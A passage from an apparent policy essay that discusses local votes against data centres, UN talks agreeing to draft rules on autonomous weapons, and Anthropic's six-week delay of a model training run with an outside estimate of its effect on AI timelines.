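The ballots are a biased sample, though, because people organise votes on data centres mainly where many residents already object to them. A company that loses in one town can often build in another. Most of the voters wanted to protect their own water and power supplies, and they did, but 40 local defeats for the industry may do little to slow data centre construction nationally. If the measures do start to limit construction, the industry can return with better terms, as towns did when they voted again on buying open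 land.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

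Any participating state can make proposals in this forum, but because it decides by consensus, any state can also block them. Until the states agree, no special rule covers autonomous weapons, and countries with the money and skill to build them may keep doing so under the general laws of war. This suits the strongest military powers, which lose nothing by prolonging the talks and have had most of what they could want under the consensus rule for 13 years.

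The November decision is a modest success for supporters of binding rules. It sets a deadline of two years instead of five and keeps a treaty possible. But the deadline puts no pressure on the powers that oppose binding rules, because they will still have none if the experts fail to agree by late 2028. Weaker states could take the question to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text and no country has a veto, but the countries that build the weapons could decline to sign the result.

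### One developer's delay

AI companies also make timing decisions that never come before a legislature. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company proposed the delay or could have blocked it. If Anthropic had done nothing, the training would have gone ahead.

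The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime and its competitors have not stopped.

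The estimate comes from a model and covers one short delay by one company, so it is weak evidence of what a pause by all the leading developers would do. It also doesn't measure the delay's other purpose, which was security. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft or an accident even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Still, the estimate suggests that a company at the frontier can choose when to train its own model but has hardly any control over when others reach the same point. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for an international effort, which is harder to arrange but would not depend on one company's schedule.
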